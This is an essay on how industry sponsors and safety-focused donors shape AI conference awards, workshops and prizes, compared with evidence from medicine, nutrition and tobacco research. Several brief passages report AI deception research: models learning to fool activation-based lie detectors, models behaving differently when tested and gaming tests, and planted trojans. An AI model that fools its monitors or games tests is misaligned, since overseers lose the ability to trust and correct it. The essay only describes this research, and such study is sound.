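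ICML spread the decision more widely. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the programme chairs say they picked 53 candidates from all eight top-level subject areas to compensate for differences in standards between areas. They then cut the list to 22, partly for topic diversity and partly for interest "beyond a niche subcommunity". An 11-member committee read anonymised copies, with two members assigned to each paper, and met to discuss them all.

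The quota by area protects small subjects, but the requirement of broad interest may hurt them, and for safety research the two effects could easily cancel out. The blinding also has limits, because two of the four programme chairs worked at Google and Microsoft, and the chairs had presumably seen authors' names before they dropped 31 candidates. At ICLR, a committee member proposed hiding names, but the committee thought this would be hard to enforce because ICLR announces accepted papers before it selects the winners.

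NeurIPS (2025) published less about its procedure but more about its judges. The programme chairs and the chairs of the datasets and benchmarks track nominated the committee, and the general chairs and accessibility chairs approved it. At least five of its 14 members (36 per cent) worked for companies, two at Google DeepMind and one each at IBM, Microsoft and Meta. This is close to the companies' share of organisers.

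The award committees also overlap. Doina Precup and Luke Zettlemoyer judged the awards at both NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026, and Yoav Artzi judged them at both ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026. The three conferences' awards are therefore not fully independent evidence of what the field values.

### Which papers won

The table counts best papers, runners-up and honourable mentions in four recent rounds of awards. The FAccT column comes from FAccT's *Announcing Best Paper Awards* (2025). The coding rule is the same as for speakers, and "responsible AI" includes the safety papers.

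| | NeurIPS 2025 | ICLR 2026 | ICML 2026 | FAccT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers honoured | 7 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Safety research | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Arguably safety research | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Responsible AI | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The paper most clearly about safety is *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which received an honourable mention at ICML. It studies what happens when developers train a language model against a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity. The model may learn to fool the detector instead of becoming honest. The paper finds that a strong penalty for being caught and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model can together prevent this. Scheming and deception is one of the rarer topics in safety research, and Silva found only 14 conference papers on it in six years. Co-author Adam Gleave co-founded the non-profit safety group FAR.AI.

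The two arguable cases made alignment more prominent, partly by drawing attention to its problems. *Artificial Hivemind*, a best paper at NeurIPS, shows that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Its abstract presents this as a long-term safety risk, and the committee noted a tension between alignment and diversity. ICML's outstanding position paper, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argues that authorities could use alignment methods to control what people read.

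ICML gives separate awards to position papers, and both of its choices for 2026 were on responsible AI. One was about how deepfake research neglects people whose images are used in fake pornography. Position papers argue for a view, so they are more likely than ordinary papers to deal with social questions. Excluding these two, the three large conferences honoured 17 papers, of which one or two were on safety. If safety papers won awards in proportion to their share of accepted papers, we would expect about one among the 17, with roughly a one-in-three chance of none. Even a complete absence would therefore have been weak evidence of bias.

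NeurIPS appears not to have announced its 2026 paper awards by the time the conference opened on December 6, but another seven papers wouldn't change the overall picture much. It would be more informative if ICML and ICLR published the subjects of the 89 candidates on their 2026 long lists, because anyone could then check whether the award committees rejected safety papers at a higher rate than others.

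The most direct evidence on sponsors comes from FAccT, which Meta sponsored in 2025. One of the conference's three best papers that year was an independent evaluation of Meta's efforts to prevent discrimination in ad delivery. It found that such measures can make the system less useful to users and advertisers without improving anyone's access to opportunities. An award for a paper critical of a sponsor's product is hard to reconcile with sponsors having a veto. The award committee included P. M. Krafft, co-author of the paper on corporate capture. But FAccT's policy bars sponsors from any say over awards, and the three larger conferences have published no such rule, so the example is weaker evidence about them.

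### Company work among the winners

The NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR announcements list authors without employers, so counting awards by company would require checking the papers themselves. The award committees' comments give some idea of the role companies play. One of the NeurIPS best papers improves a basic component of language models, and Alibaba already uses the method in its Qwen3-Next models. The committee wrote that such work was possible only with "industrial scale computing resources" and praised the authors for publishing it when others were sharing less. University groups can't easily compete for awards when the work requires those resources.

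Companies can also influence award-winning papers without writing or funding them. A NeurIPS runner-up on why larger models perform better builds on a simplified model that Anthropic developed for interpretability research. Anthropic has little presence among the conference's sponsors, but it influenced this paper by publishing a tool that other people wanted to use.

Test-of-time awards, given to papers about ten years after publication, favour companies more clearly. The NeurIPS 2025 award went to an object detection paper largely from Microsoft Research, and the ICML 2026 award went to a reinforcement learning paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers. Neither paper is about safety. For the ICML award, Kilian Weinberger, who had co-chaired the 2016 programme, drew up a shortlist of eight based on citations and reputation and consulted leading researchers. Since company papers tend to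 be cited more, this method should favour them even if every judge is impartial.

No safety papers won these two awards because few were published in 2015 and 2016. Even in 2020, Silva counted only 34 safety papers at ten conferences. Papers from the surge after 2023 won't be eligible until the mid-2030s.

### Prizes with outside money

The conferences themselves give the awards above, but when an outside donor pays for a prize, the donor can decide what it rewards. At MLSys, for instance, a sponsor can put its name on the best student paper award.

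NeurIPS also has a prize of this kind, funded by a person rather than a company. CJME, a Canadian radio station, reported that Geoffrey Hinton created it with part of his 2024 Nobel Prize money. He and the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski had agreed in 1983 that if only one of them won a Nobel for their joint work, they would share the money. According to NeurIPS's *Announcing the 2025 Sejnowski-Hinton Prize* (2025), the award goes each year to a paper from the past ten years on computational theories of the brain, whose authors share $10,000. Hinton and Sejnowski sat on the seven-person committee that chose the first winner.

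For $10,000 a year, the arrangement lets a donor choose a subject, help pick the winner and have NeurIPS announce the result. A Bronze exhibitor's place costs $12,000 and includes none of that. Nobody is likely to object to two eminent scientists rewarding work on the brain this way. A donor who cared about alignment could propose a similar prize, and so could a company that wanted to promote its own idea of safety.

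## Workshops, competitions and side events

Donors who care about alignment have mostly funded prizes at workshops and contests rather than the conferences' main awards. Workshops suit them because, once NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR has approved one, its outside organisers choose the speakers and papers and can raise their own money.

### How organisers get a workshop

A proposal for NeurIPS 2026 could have three pages on the workshop itself and two on the people running it. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues (2026) told reviewers to judge whether the topic was important and timely, how much discussion there would be, and how experienced and diverse the team was. Each proposal went to at least two reviewers. The six workshop chairs then decided by consensus rather than on scores alone.

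The organisers accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals, or 22 per cent. The acceptance rate was much higher in 2022, when NeurIPS accepted 63 of 106 proposals, or 59 per cent (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*).

New NeurIPS limits in 2026 allow at most eight organisers per workshop and two proposals per person. The conference's 2025 schedule listed 18 organisers for a workshop on responsible foundation models at the Mexico City site, ten more than the new limit allows.

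Conflict-of-interest rules bar chairs and reviewers from influencing a decision about any workshop with an organiser from their own organisation. For a large corporation this applies worldwide, so a reviewer at Google can't help approve a proposal from a Google colleague in any country. Reviewers also can't later accept an invitation to speak at a workshop they reviewed.

But the same guidance recommends teams that span academia and industry and discourages teams from a single institution. A university group probably has a better chance of acceptance if its team includes a company researcher. This gives companies a way into the workshop programme that doesn't depend on sponsorship.

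Far fewer people choose the workshops at ICML. Neu and Paquette (2026) explain in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they chose 44 workshops from 247 proposals themselves, without outside reviewers. They cut the list to about 70 good proposals, compared those on similar topics, and made some final choices "reflecting our personal taste as scientists". At least 60 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and Neu and Paquette accepted only a handful of these to leave room for other subjects.

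ICLR had 74 reviewers for 135 valid workshop proposals and accepted 40, as many as the venue had rooms for. According to *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, by Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, one of the four workshop chairs worked at Google DeepMind and the other three at universities.

### Who pays for a workshop

NeurIPS provides workshops with a room, sound equipment, poster boards and five free registrations. It does not pay for anyone's travel, and according to Zamzmi and colleagues' *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops*, some past workshops raised outside money to bring in speakers. Organisers or their sponsors pay for extras such as catering and sponsor tables.

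Under this arrangement, money has some indirect influence on which proposals are selected. Reviewers find it hard to support a proposal without confirmed speakers, and speakers have to appear in person, which in 2026 could mean a flight to Sydney. Organisers with a sponsor can more easily promise that speakers will attend. Speakers from companies are also cheaper to invite, since their employers usually pay for the trip.

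The NeurIPS call and guidance contain no request that proposers name their sponsors and no limit on what a sponsor may get in return. They forbid organisers from speaking at their own workshops but don't mention talks by sponsors' employees, so an organiser could presumably invite one to speak.

Companies fund some workshops. The organisers of an ICLR 2026 workshop on designing biological molecules advertised backing from industry sponsors, including a laboratory challenge that Adaptyv Bio sponsored. They also planned a seed-grant competition. It is hard to say how common such funding is in safety research because there is no central list of workshop sponsors.

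### How many workshops are about safety

The table classifies three 2026 programmes and one earlier one by title, using the same categories as for the paper awards. Titles that name safety, alignment, model security or failures of AI agents count as safety research. Those on interpretability or general robustness count as arguable. "Responsible AI" includes both groups, plus subjects such as privacy, fairness, trustworthy evaluation and military use.

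| | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2026 | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops | 59 | 40 | 44 | 102 |
| Safety research | 1 (2%) | 3 (8%) | 3 (7%) | 5 (5%) |
| Arguably safety research | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Responsible AI | 8 (14%) | 9 (23%) | 9 (20%) | 20 (20%) |

The 2022 column leaves out a cancelled workshop and a few that the announcement didn't list, and the ICML announcement is also slightly incomplete.

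The five safety workshops at NeurIPS 2026 are:

- *Agents in the Wild*, on the safety and security of AI agents
- *Who Verifies the Agents?*
- *Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems*
- *Foundations of Language Model Security*
- *Workshop on Child Safety in AI*.

Two ICLR workshops don't count as safety research here, based on their descriptions. *Representational Alignment* compares artificial neural networks with brains, though its title sounds like safety research. The other workshop was on AI that improves itself, a prospect that worries many safety researchers, but its description is mostly about how to build such systems and only briefly mentions governing them.

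Across the three 2026 programmes, 6 per cent of workshops were on safety, or 11 per cent counting the arguable cases. Silva put safety, including interpretability, at 6.4 per cent of papers in 2025. Safety's share of workshops is therefore about the same as its share of papers, and possibly higher. Responsible AI has a much larger share of workshops (a fifth) than of papers (about 8 per cent), though some of that gap must arise because organisers like to use the word "trustworthy".

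NeurIPS went from one safety workshop in 2022 to five, but the whole programme grew by about 60 per cent over the same period, and chance could easily explain the rest of the increase.

A few groups of organisers also account for much of the total. *Agents in the Wild* ran at ICLR in April and ICML in July and has a third edition at NeurIPS in December, making up three of the year's 11 safety workshops. Without the series, safety's share would have been more than a quarter lower. Neu and Paquette say they weighed repeat workshops against new teams case by case, so one such decision by two people can noticeably change how visible safety is at ICML.

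The definition of safety research matters even more than who organises the workshops. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple account on which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI is safety research. Most of the 38 responsible AI workshops in 2026 would count as safety research on that account. They argue that it conflicts with how people in the field tend to talk about AI safety. The dispute over funding also centres on this conflict.

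### From reliability to existential risk

Early safety workshops presented safety as an engineering problem. Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, sent out the call for *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* for ICML in June 2016 (Steinhardt, *CfP*, 2016). Its question was how to be confident that a system that had worked well in the past would keep working on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and its examples were self-driving cars and surgical assistants.

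A second edition, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, followed at NeurIPS that December. Its abstract also included the question of how to deploy autonomous systems safely at a scale that makes human monitoring difficult or infeasible, a problem safety researchers would now call oversight.

All five organisers worked at universities, two at Stanford and one each at Berkeley, Cambridge and Toronto. The co-sponsor was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to humanity. In *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, CSER counts 29 safety papers at the workshop and explains that such meetings embed safety in the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish. CSER evidently wanted to influence what machine learning researchers worked on and was open about this.

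*NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022) announced what its organisers believed was the first workshop at a leading machine learning conference to discuss existential risks from AI explicitly. The workshop offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk. To qualify, authors had to engage with existing arguments for such risks or with strategies to reduce them.

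The second $50,000 is the clearest example at these conferences of money aimed at a topic. A researcher with a finished paper on detecting unusual inputs, for example, could win some of it by adding a good discussion of existential risk, without changing any experiments. The prize rewarded how research was presented, but it may also have led some people to read the arguments for the first time, and a few of them may have changed what they studied next.

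It is very hard to tell whether it did, because the workshop took place online on December 9, nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT and gave researchers another reason to take up safety.

Recent workshops have covered subjects that rarely appear in the main programme. Silva found only one paper on biological risk at ten conferences in six years. In 2025 NeurIPS held a workshop on the subject, *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI*, with a talk by Yoshua Bengio and a paper on testing what AI agents can do in biology. The morning's invited speakers included people from Princeton, Stanford and biotechnology companies.

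NeurIPS doesn't publish workshop papers in its proceedings, so counts like Silva's miss them. A workshop offers a new safety topic an audience and some discussion, but a workshop paper carries less prestige than a main-track paper. Authors can develop the work and submit it to the main track later.

### What donors have paid for

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has funded workshops at all three large conferences. Much of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* (2025) records one such grant, for a meeting held with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports research on existential risks. The table also includes prizes from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit.

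| Event | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning and Computer Security*, NeurIPS 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $6,771 |
| *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, ICLR 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $3,500 |
| *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning*, ICML 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $370 |
| *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, ICLR 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $3,000 |
| Technical AI governance workshop, ICML 2025 | Good Ventures | $12,545 |
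| Two-day alignment meeting before NeurIPS 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $166,500 |
| Prizes for safety benchmark ideas, 2023 | CAIS | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| SafeBench benchmark contest, 2025 | CAIS, with Schmidt Sciences | $250,000 |

The first five grants total $26,186, which is less than a Gold exhibitor pays for one year at NeurIPS. Sums this small can't have persuaded many people to change fields, though they may have determined whether a particular speaker could come. The $370 went to a workshop on involving the public in the design of AI, which is closer to responsible AI than to alignment.

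The $3,500 went to ICLR itself, to pay for best-paper awards at a workshop on one named subject. No tier on the NeurIPS or ICML price lists gives a company anything so specific. FAccT puts all contributions into a single fund, so under its present policy it couldn't accept such a gift from either a company or a charity.

The larger prizes went to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. In *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, CAIS offered $50,000 to $100,000 for each winning idea for a benchmark that would motivate or advance work to reduce existential risk. It later ran the SafeBench competition, announced in *$250K in Prizes* and supported by Schmidt Sciences, a charity co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

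A successful benchmark could influence the main conferences more than a workshop does. If CAIS pays for a good test of whether models lie, other researchers can run their own models on it and submit papers on the results for years. None of those papers would need to acknowledge CAIS or Schmidt Sciences as a funder, so a study based on acknowledgements would miss the connection.

In *Field Building*, CAIS also lists competitions at conferences among its projects. In one, at NeurIPS 2022, entrants tried to detect trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a neural network. The aim was to learn whether defenders or attackers have the advantage. Another offered three best-paper awards for research on robustness at ECCV, a computer vision conference. Entrants in a contest like this spend weeks working on a precise problem.

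As the title *Field Building* suggests, CAIS wants more people to do safety research. A trading firm with a booth at ICML seems to want job applicants, whatever they study. So there is much better evidence that donors intend to change the research agenda than that corporate sponsors do, but the evidence that they have changed it is equally thin for both groups.

### The Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI, the safety non-profit that Adam Gleave co-founded, holds its Alignment Workshops alongside the main conferences but outside their programmes, so they don't need a conference committee's approval.

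Open Philanthropy's $166,500 grant for the 2023 meeting equals about 6 per cent of what NeurIPS received from all its sponsors that year. The meeting took place in New Orleans just before NeurIPS began there. In 2025, over 150 researchers attended a workshop in Singapore the day before ICLR (FAR.AI, *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, 2025). Over 300 came to San Diego that December, just before NeurIPS, to discuss evidence that advanced models already deceive people and behave differently when they detect a test (FAR.AI, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, 2025). FAR.AI's overview of the series, *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*, lists a workshop in Seoul on July 6, 2026, the day before ICML's main sessions began there.

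Holding the workshop alongside a conference saves on travel, since many of the people FAR.AI wants are coming anyway. Newcomers to the subject can also attend for a day or two without a separate trip. FAR.AI uses an expression-of-interest form, so it has more control over who attends than NeurIPS has at its own workshops.

OpenAI and Anthropic spend little or nothing on sponsoring the conferences, but each had someone on the five-member committee for the San Diego programme, where attendees were likely to discuss the two companies' models. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop* lists the members: Adam Kalai of OpenAI, Roger Grosse of Anthropic and the University of Toronto, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon, Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, and Gleave.

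That doesn't seem to have kept unwelcome subjects off the programme. Deception, sabotage and models that game their tests are embarrassing for developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic discuss these risks in public and employ people to work on them. Research on how a chatbot company treats its data workers would be a better test of the committee's independence.

Side events could also make safety research less visible at the main conferences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks. The 300 people in San Diego were about 1 per cent of the number registered for NeurIPS that week. If the best discussions of alignment happen among those 300, other NeurIPS attendees may not hear them. But most of the 300 were presumably going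 on to NeurIPS and could talk to other attendees there, so this is more of a risk than an observed loss.

### The case against the donors

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* that people who believe in effective altruism and worry about existential risk have formed a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They write that web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions sustain the community, and that its members carry its ideas into companies, universities and government. K. Jazwinska, who wrote the posts on conference sponsorship, collaborated with Ahmed on this research (Princeton CITP).

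Money is an important part of Ahmed and colleagues' account of how the community works. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, and they think this helped bring ideas about existential risk into the mainstream. They don't compare conferences that received such money with those that didn't.

Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a stronger claim, from the special journal issue in which the paper appeared, that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what can be said in computer science publications. As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with the conference programmes. FAccT accepted work attacking corporate capture of the conference itself, and ICML gave an award to a paper that accuses alignment researchers of helping censors.

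Silva argues that the frameworks published by leading AI developers determine which tests people build, and that these tests then affect which research can be funded and published. The frameworks set out which dangers would make a developer add safeguards or delay a model. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but leave out racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions.

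Silva's counts are consistent with this but don't test it. Of 254 papers on race, 55 per cent appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5 per cent of all papers in the sample. Papers on race are therefore nearly absent from the large conferences, where safety research has grown most. But they could have been just as rare without money from safety donors, and ethics papers as a whole became more common over the same years.

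### How deep the divide is

Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. One would expect few researchers to work on both if donors had divided the two fields. Roytburg and Miller also suggest that separate conferences, funding streams and university departments sustain the divide, but they collected no data on funding, so their claim about it is a guess.

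Roytburg and Miller's best evidence of separation between safety and ethics researchers comes from chains of co-authors. If A wrote a paper with B, and B wrote one with C, A can reach C in two steps. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author could reach each other. The figure rose to 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, so the gap is real but not enormous.

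A few people connect safety and ethics research, but mostly because some researchers have a great many co-authors, whatever they work on. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest co-authorship chains between the two fields, and on 53 per cent when the labels were shuffled. Losing a few of these authors would break many chains between any two subjects.

Many researchers also work on both safety and ethics. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample, 51 per cent had used keywords from both fields. Because the labels depend on keywords, some of these authors may only have mentioned fairness in a paper on robustness. Even so, the figure suggests that safety and ethics are not two separate camps.

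It would help to know how divided other neighbouring fields are. Robotics and language researchers probably don't write many papers together either, and nobody attributes that to donors. Roytburg and Miller have released their data, so someone could run the same analysis on two such fields. If safety and ethics authors turned out to be no further apart than researchers in those two fields, there would be little division left for funding to explain.

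### Whether donors filled a gap

Donors defend their funding by saying that nobody else would pay. Companies have good reasons to fund research that improves their products, but Delaney and colleagues expected them to neglect some safety topics without outside money. Governments were late to fund safety research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a study of the field's funding and publications, describes safety as a "one-donor field" until government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Before then, if that donor had funded fairness instead, very little money would have been left for alignment.

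This defence works well for the period before 2023, but it doesn't fully answer the critics' complaint that harms already happening deserved the money more. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument, which holds that attention to unlikely disasters uses up money and talent that could help people whom AI harms today. Whether the critics are right depends partly on how likely one thinks an AI catastrophe is, and counting papers can't settle that.

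The distraction argument also assumes that safety and ethics compete for the same limited supply of money, which is only partly true. The MacArthur and Ford foundations and Luminate sponsored FAccT but don't appear among the funders of the safety workshops and prizes above. Schmidt Sciences supported SafeBench and also sponsored FAccT in 2025, so a donor like it may have to choose between safety and ethics. Open Philanthropy, however, would probably never have given FAccT much of its money for reducing risks from advanced AI.

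Funding and research topics also match less closely than one might expect. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that interpretability gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. In governance, the funding came before the publications. Interpretability makes up more than a third of Silva's safety papers, so the biggest safety topic at the conferences received little money from donors. Companies such as Anthropic paid for it, mostly through salaries.

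The closest thing to an experiment came when FTX went bankrupt in late 2022 and its Future Fund dissolved. Safety research's share of conference papers still more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. This is only weak evidence that the subject didn't depend on the fund, because chatbots and government money arrived at almost the same time, other donors stayed, and people the fund had helped train may have published later.

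Donors may soon be harder to separate from companies. In *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, the grant platform Manifund expects an unprecedented amount of money for effective altruist causes, from sales of Anthropic and OpenAI shares and from OpenAI's new foundation. Suppose an Anthropic employee sells some shares and pays for a prize at an alignment workshop. The conference would see a private donor, and Anthropic would have no say in the gift, but the donor would still have a reason to think well of Anthropic's approach to safety. To notice this connection, conferences that publish their exhibitors' names would also need to ask workshop organisers where prize money comes from.

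## Measured effects of sponsorship in medicine, nutrition and tobacco research

Researchers have studied industry funding for much longer in health than in machine learning, and lawsuits and public records laws have given them access to company documents. Health researchers know more about sponsored research than about sponsored conferences. Wang notes that earlier work on conference sponsorship comes mainly from medicine and public health and is either qualitative or limited to case studies of particular sponsors. Such work can show how a sponsor influences a programme, but not how often this happens.

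### Research agendas and biased findings

The broadest review, published by Alice Fabbri and colleagues in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2018, searched all fields and found 36 studies of how industry sponsorship affects what researchers study. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour questions about things it can sell, according to the University of Sydney (2018), where Fabbri worked. Another seven used internal company documents to show how companies had redirected whole fields towards topics that supported their legal and policy positions. The other ten relied on surveys and interviews, in which researchers were generally aware of the risk that sponsorship could influence what they studied.

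An agenda effect can mislead readers even when every study is accurate. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of research projects funded by food companies. About 40 per cent of the projects dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and 10 per cent with highly processed food. Someone who read only this research might conclude that diet hardly mattered.

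That analysis covered only industry-funded projects, so it doesn't show what other funders would have chosen. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017) did compare funders, using studies that follow groups of people over time, and found no significant difference in topics. But few of those studies disclosed food industry money, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

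If sponsorship biases findings, sponsored studies should favour a particular conclusion more often than other studies do. Times Higher Education's *Industry-backed research ‘much more supportive’ of Big Food* (2020) reports that 56 per cent of nutrition papers with industry involvement reached conclusions favourable to the industry, compared with 10 per cent of papers with no declared connection. An earlier analysis found a difference in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant, according to the University of Sydney's *Full extent of bias into food industry research remains unknown* (2016). Companies may also get favourable findings by funding studies that they expect to go well, so bias in the findings can overlap with bias in which studies are funded.

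The largest effect is in tobacco research. Lisa Bero, who summarised the evidence for the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), said that reviews sponsored by the tobacco industry were almost 90 times more likely than others to conclude that second-hand smoke was harmless. This is presumably a ratio of odds, which can be much larger than a ratio of probabilities. As a ratio of odds, the nutrition papers' figure would be about 11 instead of 6. The tobacco effect is very large on either measure. Bero also checked each review's topic, year and peer-review status, and found that none of these was associated with its conclusion.

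### Coca-Cola and the physical activity congress

The best-documented case of a sponsor influencing a conference programme involves the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health. Coca-Cola gave A$100,000 for the 2012 meeting in Sydney and about US$249,000 for the 2014 meeting in Rio de Janeiro. *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* (Wood, Ruskin and Sacks, 2020) analysed five email exchanges between Rhona Applebaum, the company's chief health and science officer, and academics it had funded. The emails were among 36,931 pages that four American universities released under public records laws.

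In a 2012 memo, Coca-Cola said it took no part in deliberations about the congress's agenda, topics or speakers. Yet Applebaum had encouraged one professor to submit a talk on changing behaviour and another to submit one on energy balance, the relation between the calories people eat and those they burn. Both gave talks on roughly those subjects. Before the 2014 congress, Applebaum suggested sessions on exercise and individual motivation.

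The most damaging email came from Pedro Hallal, chairman of the 2014 congress. Hallal and Applebaum had agreed by phone to hold a session on ISCOLE, a large childhood obesity study that Coca-Cola sponsored. Hallal told one of the study's leaders that the 90-minute session would be "part of our sponsorship agreement" and asked him and Applebaum to suggest four or five speakers. Applebaum replied that Coca-Cola would help with travel.

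This email is strong evidence that a sponsor got time on a scientific programme in return for money. The rest of the evidence is weaker, because the professors were already working on exercise and a congress on physical activity would have included many talks about it whoever paid. Wood and colleagues had no comparable congress without Coca-Cola's money, so they couldn't measure how much the money changed the programme. Ruskin also runs US Right to Know, the campaign group that requested the emails.

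The society behind the congress said it had not known about these discussions. Griffin (2020) reports in *Coca-Cola sought to shift blame for obesity by funding public health conferences* that the society said local hosts had been responsible for earlier congresses. In 2017 the society adopted a policy of refusing money from organisations whose aims conflict with promoting health, and it now helps decide on sponsors. A separation rule at NeurIPS would likewise have to bind both the Foundation and each year's organisers.

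Without the records requests, no outsider could have contradicted Coca-Cola's memo. Public records laws generally don't cover companies or private universities, but some organisers of machine learning conferences work at public universities, where a researcher could make similar requests.

### Sponsored speakers and sessions

*Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers* (Gunnarsson, Ruskin and colleagues, 2022) identified 239 events held between 2009 and 2018, using 22 records requests in the United States and Britain. Coca-Cola funded 158 of them. It gave money directly to the organisers of 28, supported 70 through other organisations, and paid speakers at 60. The requests went to institutions whose researchers had acknowledged corporate funding or were known to work with industry, so the figures don't show how common Coca-Cola's support was in public health generally.

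Sponsors could buy influence cheaply. Coca-Cola paid $30,000 to be the keynote sponsor of a 2015 congress on the US National Physical Activity Plan, and could choose a keynote speaker. A Gold exhibitor at NeurIPS pays more than that for a stand and has no say over speakers.

Payments to speakers would be harder to detect than the items on a sponsorship price list. Gunnarsson and colleagues found no disclosure of this support in the conference programmes. Before a 2012 talk in Turkey, a Coca-Cola employee assured a speaker that the company's name and sponsorship would not be mentioned at a press meeting afterwards. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR don't usually list their speakers' grants either.

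Gunnarsson and colleagues didn't test whether Coca-Cola's attempts to influence agendas succeeded, but they cite a Brazilian conference whose organisers cancelled a debate on childhood obesity for fear of putting off sponsors. If that account is right, no sponsor needed to ask for the cancellation, and a search of sponsors' emails might have found no evidence of their influence.

Medical conferences also tend to give sponsors a larger part of the programme than machine learning conferences do. *Transparency and conflicts of interest disclosure at an international periodontology conference* (Faggion, 2026) found that the dental industry sponsored 30 of the 74 main lectures at a 2025 congress on gum disease. Under the congress's procedures, companies propose the subjects, speakers and chairs of industry sessions, and the organisers approve them. Nearly half of the presenters said nothing about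 conflicts of interest. *Scientific Meetings in Medical Oncology* found that drug companies had organised more than half of the meetings studied and sponsored almost all of them. NeurIPS keeps sponsors' own sessions in its Expo, so sponsors probably influence its main programme less often than they do at these medical meetings.

### What audiences notice

Doctors who attend sponsored courses rarely report bias. Steinman, Boscardin and colleagues (2010), in *Commercial influence and learner-perceived bias in continuing medical education*, examined attendees' evaluations of 213 accredited courses run by one university. According to Landers (2010), companies paid at least half the cost of 46 courses, and a third of the 213 had no commercial support. For the median course, 97 per cent of respondents said it was free of commercial bias, and attendees were no more likely to report bias in courses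 that received more company money.

The trade magazine MM&M reported that a Cleveland Clinic study found no evidence that commercial support led attendees to perceive bias. MM&M also covered a study of online courses, in which 0.84 per cent of participants saw bias in commercially supported courses and 0.48 per cent saw it in the others. The medical website Medscape, which had an interest in the result, sponsored the study of online courses.

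Doctors do worry about sponsorship in general. In a survey of 770 physicians and other health professionals described by Krupa (2011), nearly 90 per cent said that commercial support creates the potential for bias. Only 15 per cent wanted to abolish it, though 42 per cent said they would pay higher fees to reduce or end it. The courses they attended may have been balanced, or the doctors may have failed to recognise the bias.

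Sponsorship of medical courses may affect what doctors prescribe. At the 2015 Cologne Consensus Conference on medical education, Klaus Lieb of the German Medical Association's drug commission presented data showing that doctors who attended sponsored courses prescribed more patented drugs relative to generic ones. However, doctors who already preferred new drugs may have been more likely to attend.

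Asking NeurIPS attendees whether the talks seemed biased wouldn't show whether sponsorship had affected the agenda, because they wouldn't know which speakers the organisers had decided against. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* raises the same problem with surveys of researchers, who may not recognise outside influences on their own choice of topics.

### The comparison with tobacco companies

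Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, ask readers to imagine a health policy conference that discusses the harms of smoking but is funded mainly by tobacco companies. They argue that machine learning has accepted much the same arrangement. Their title alludes to Project Whitecoat, through which the tobacco industry secretly recruited sympathetic scientists.

In 1954, after reports linking smoking to cancer, tobacco companies ran a joint advertisement in over 400 American newspapers. The companies promised to put people's health first and to work with those protecting it. They also set up a body that became the Council for Tobacco Research, which by 1986 claimed over $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. Most of its money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually made the funding decisions, and they rejected proposals that accepted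 that smoking was dangerous. The public learned about this only when the industry's documents came out in litigation.

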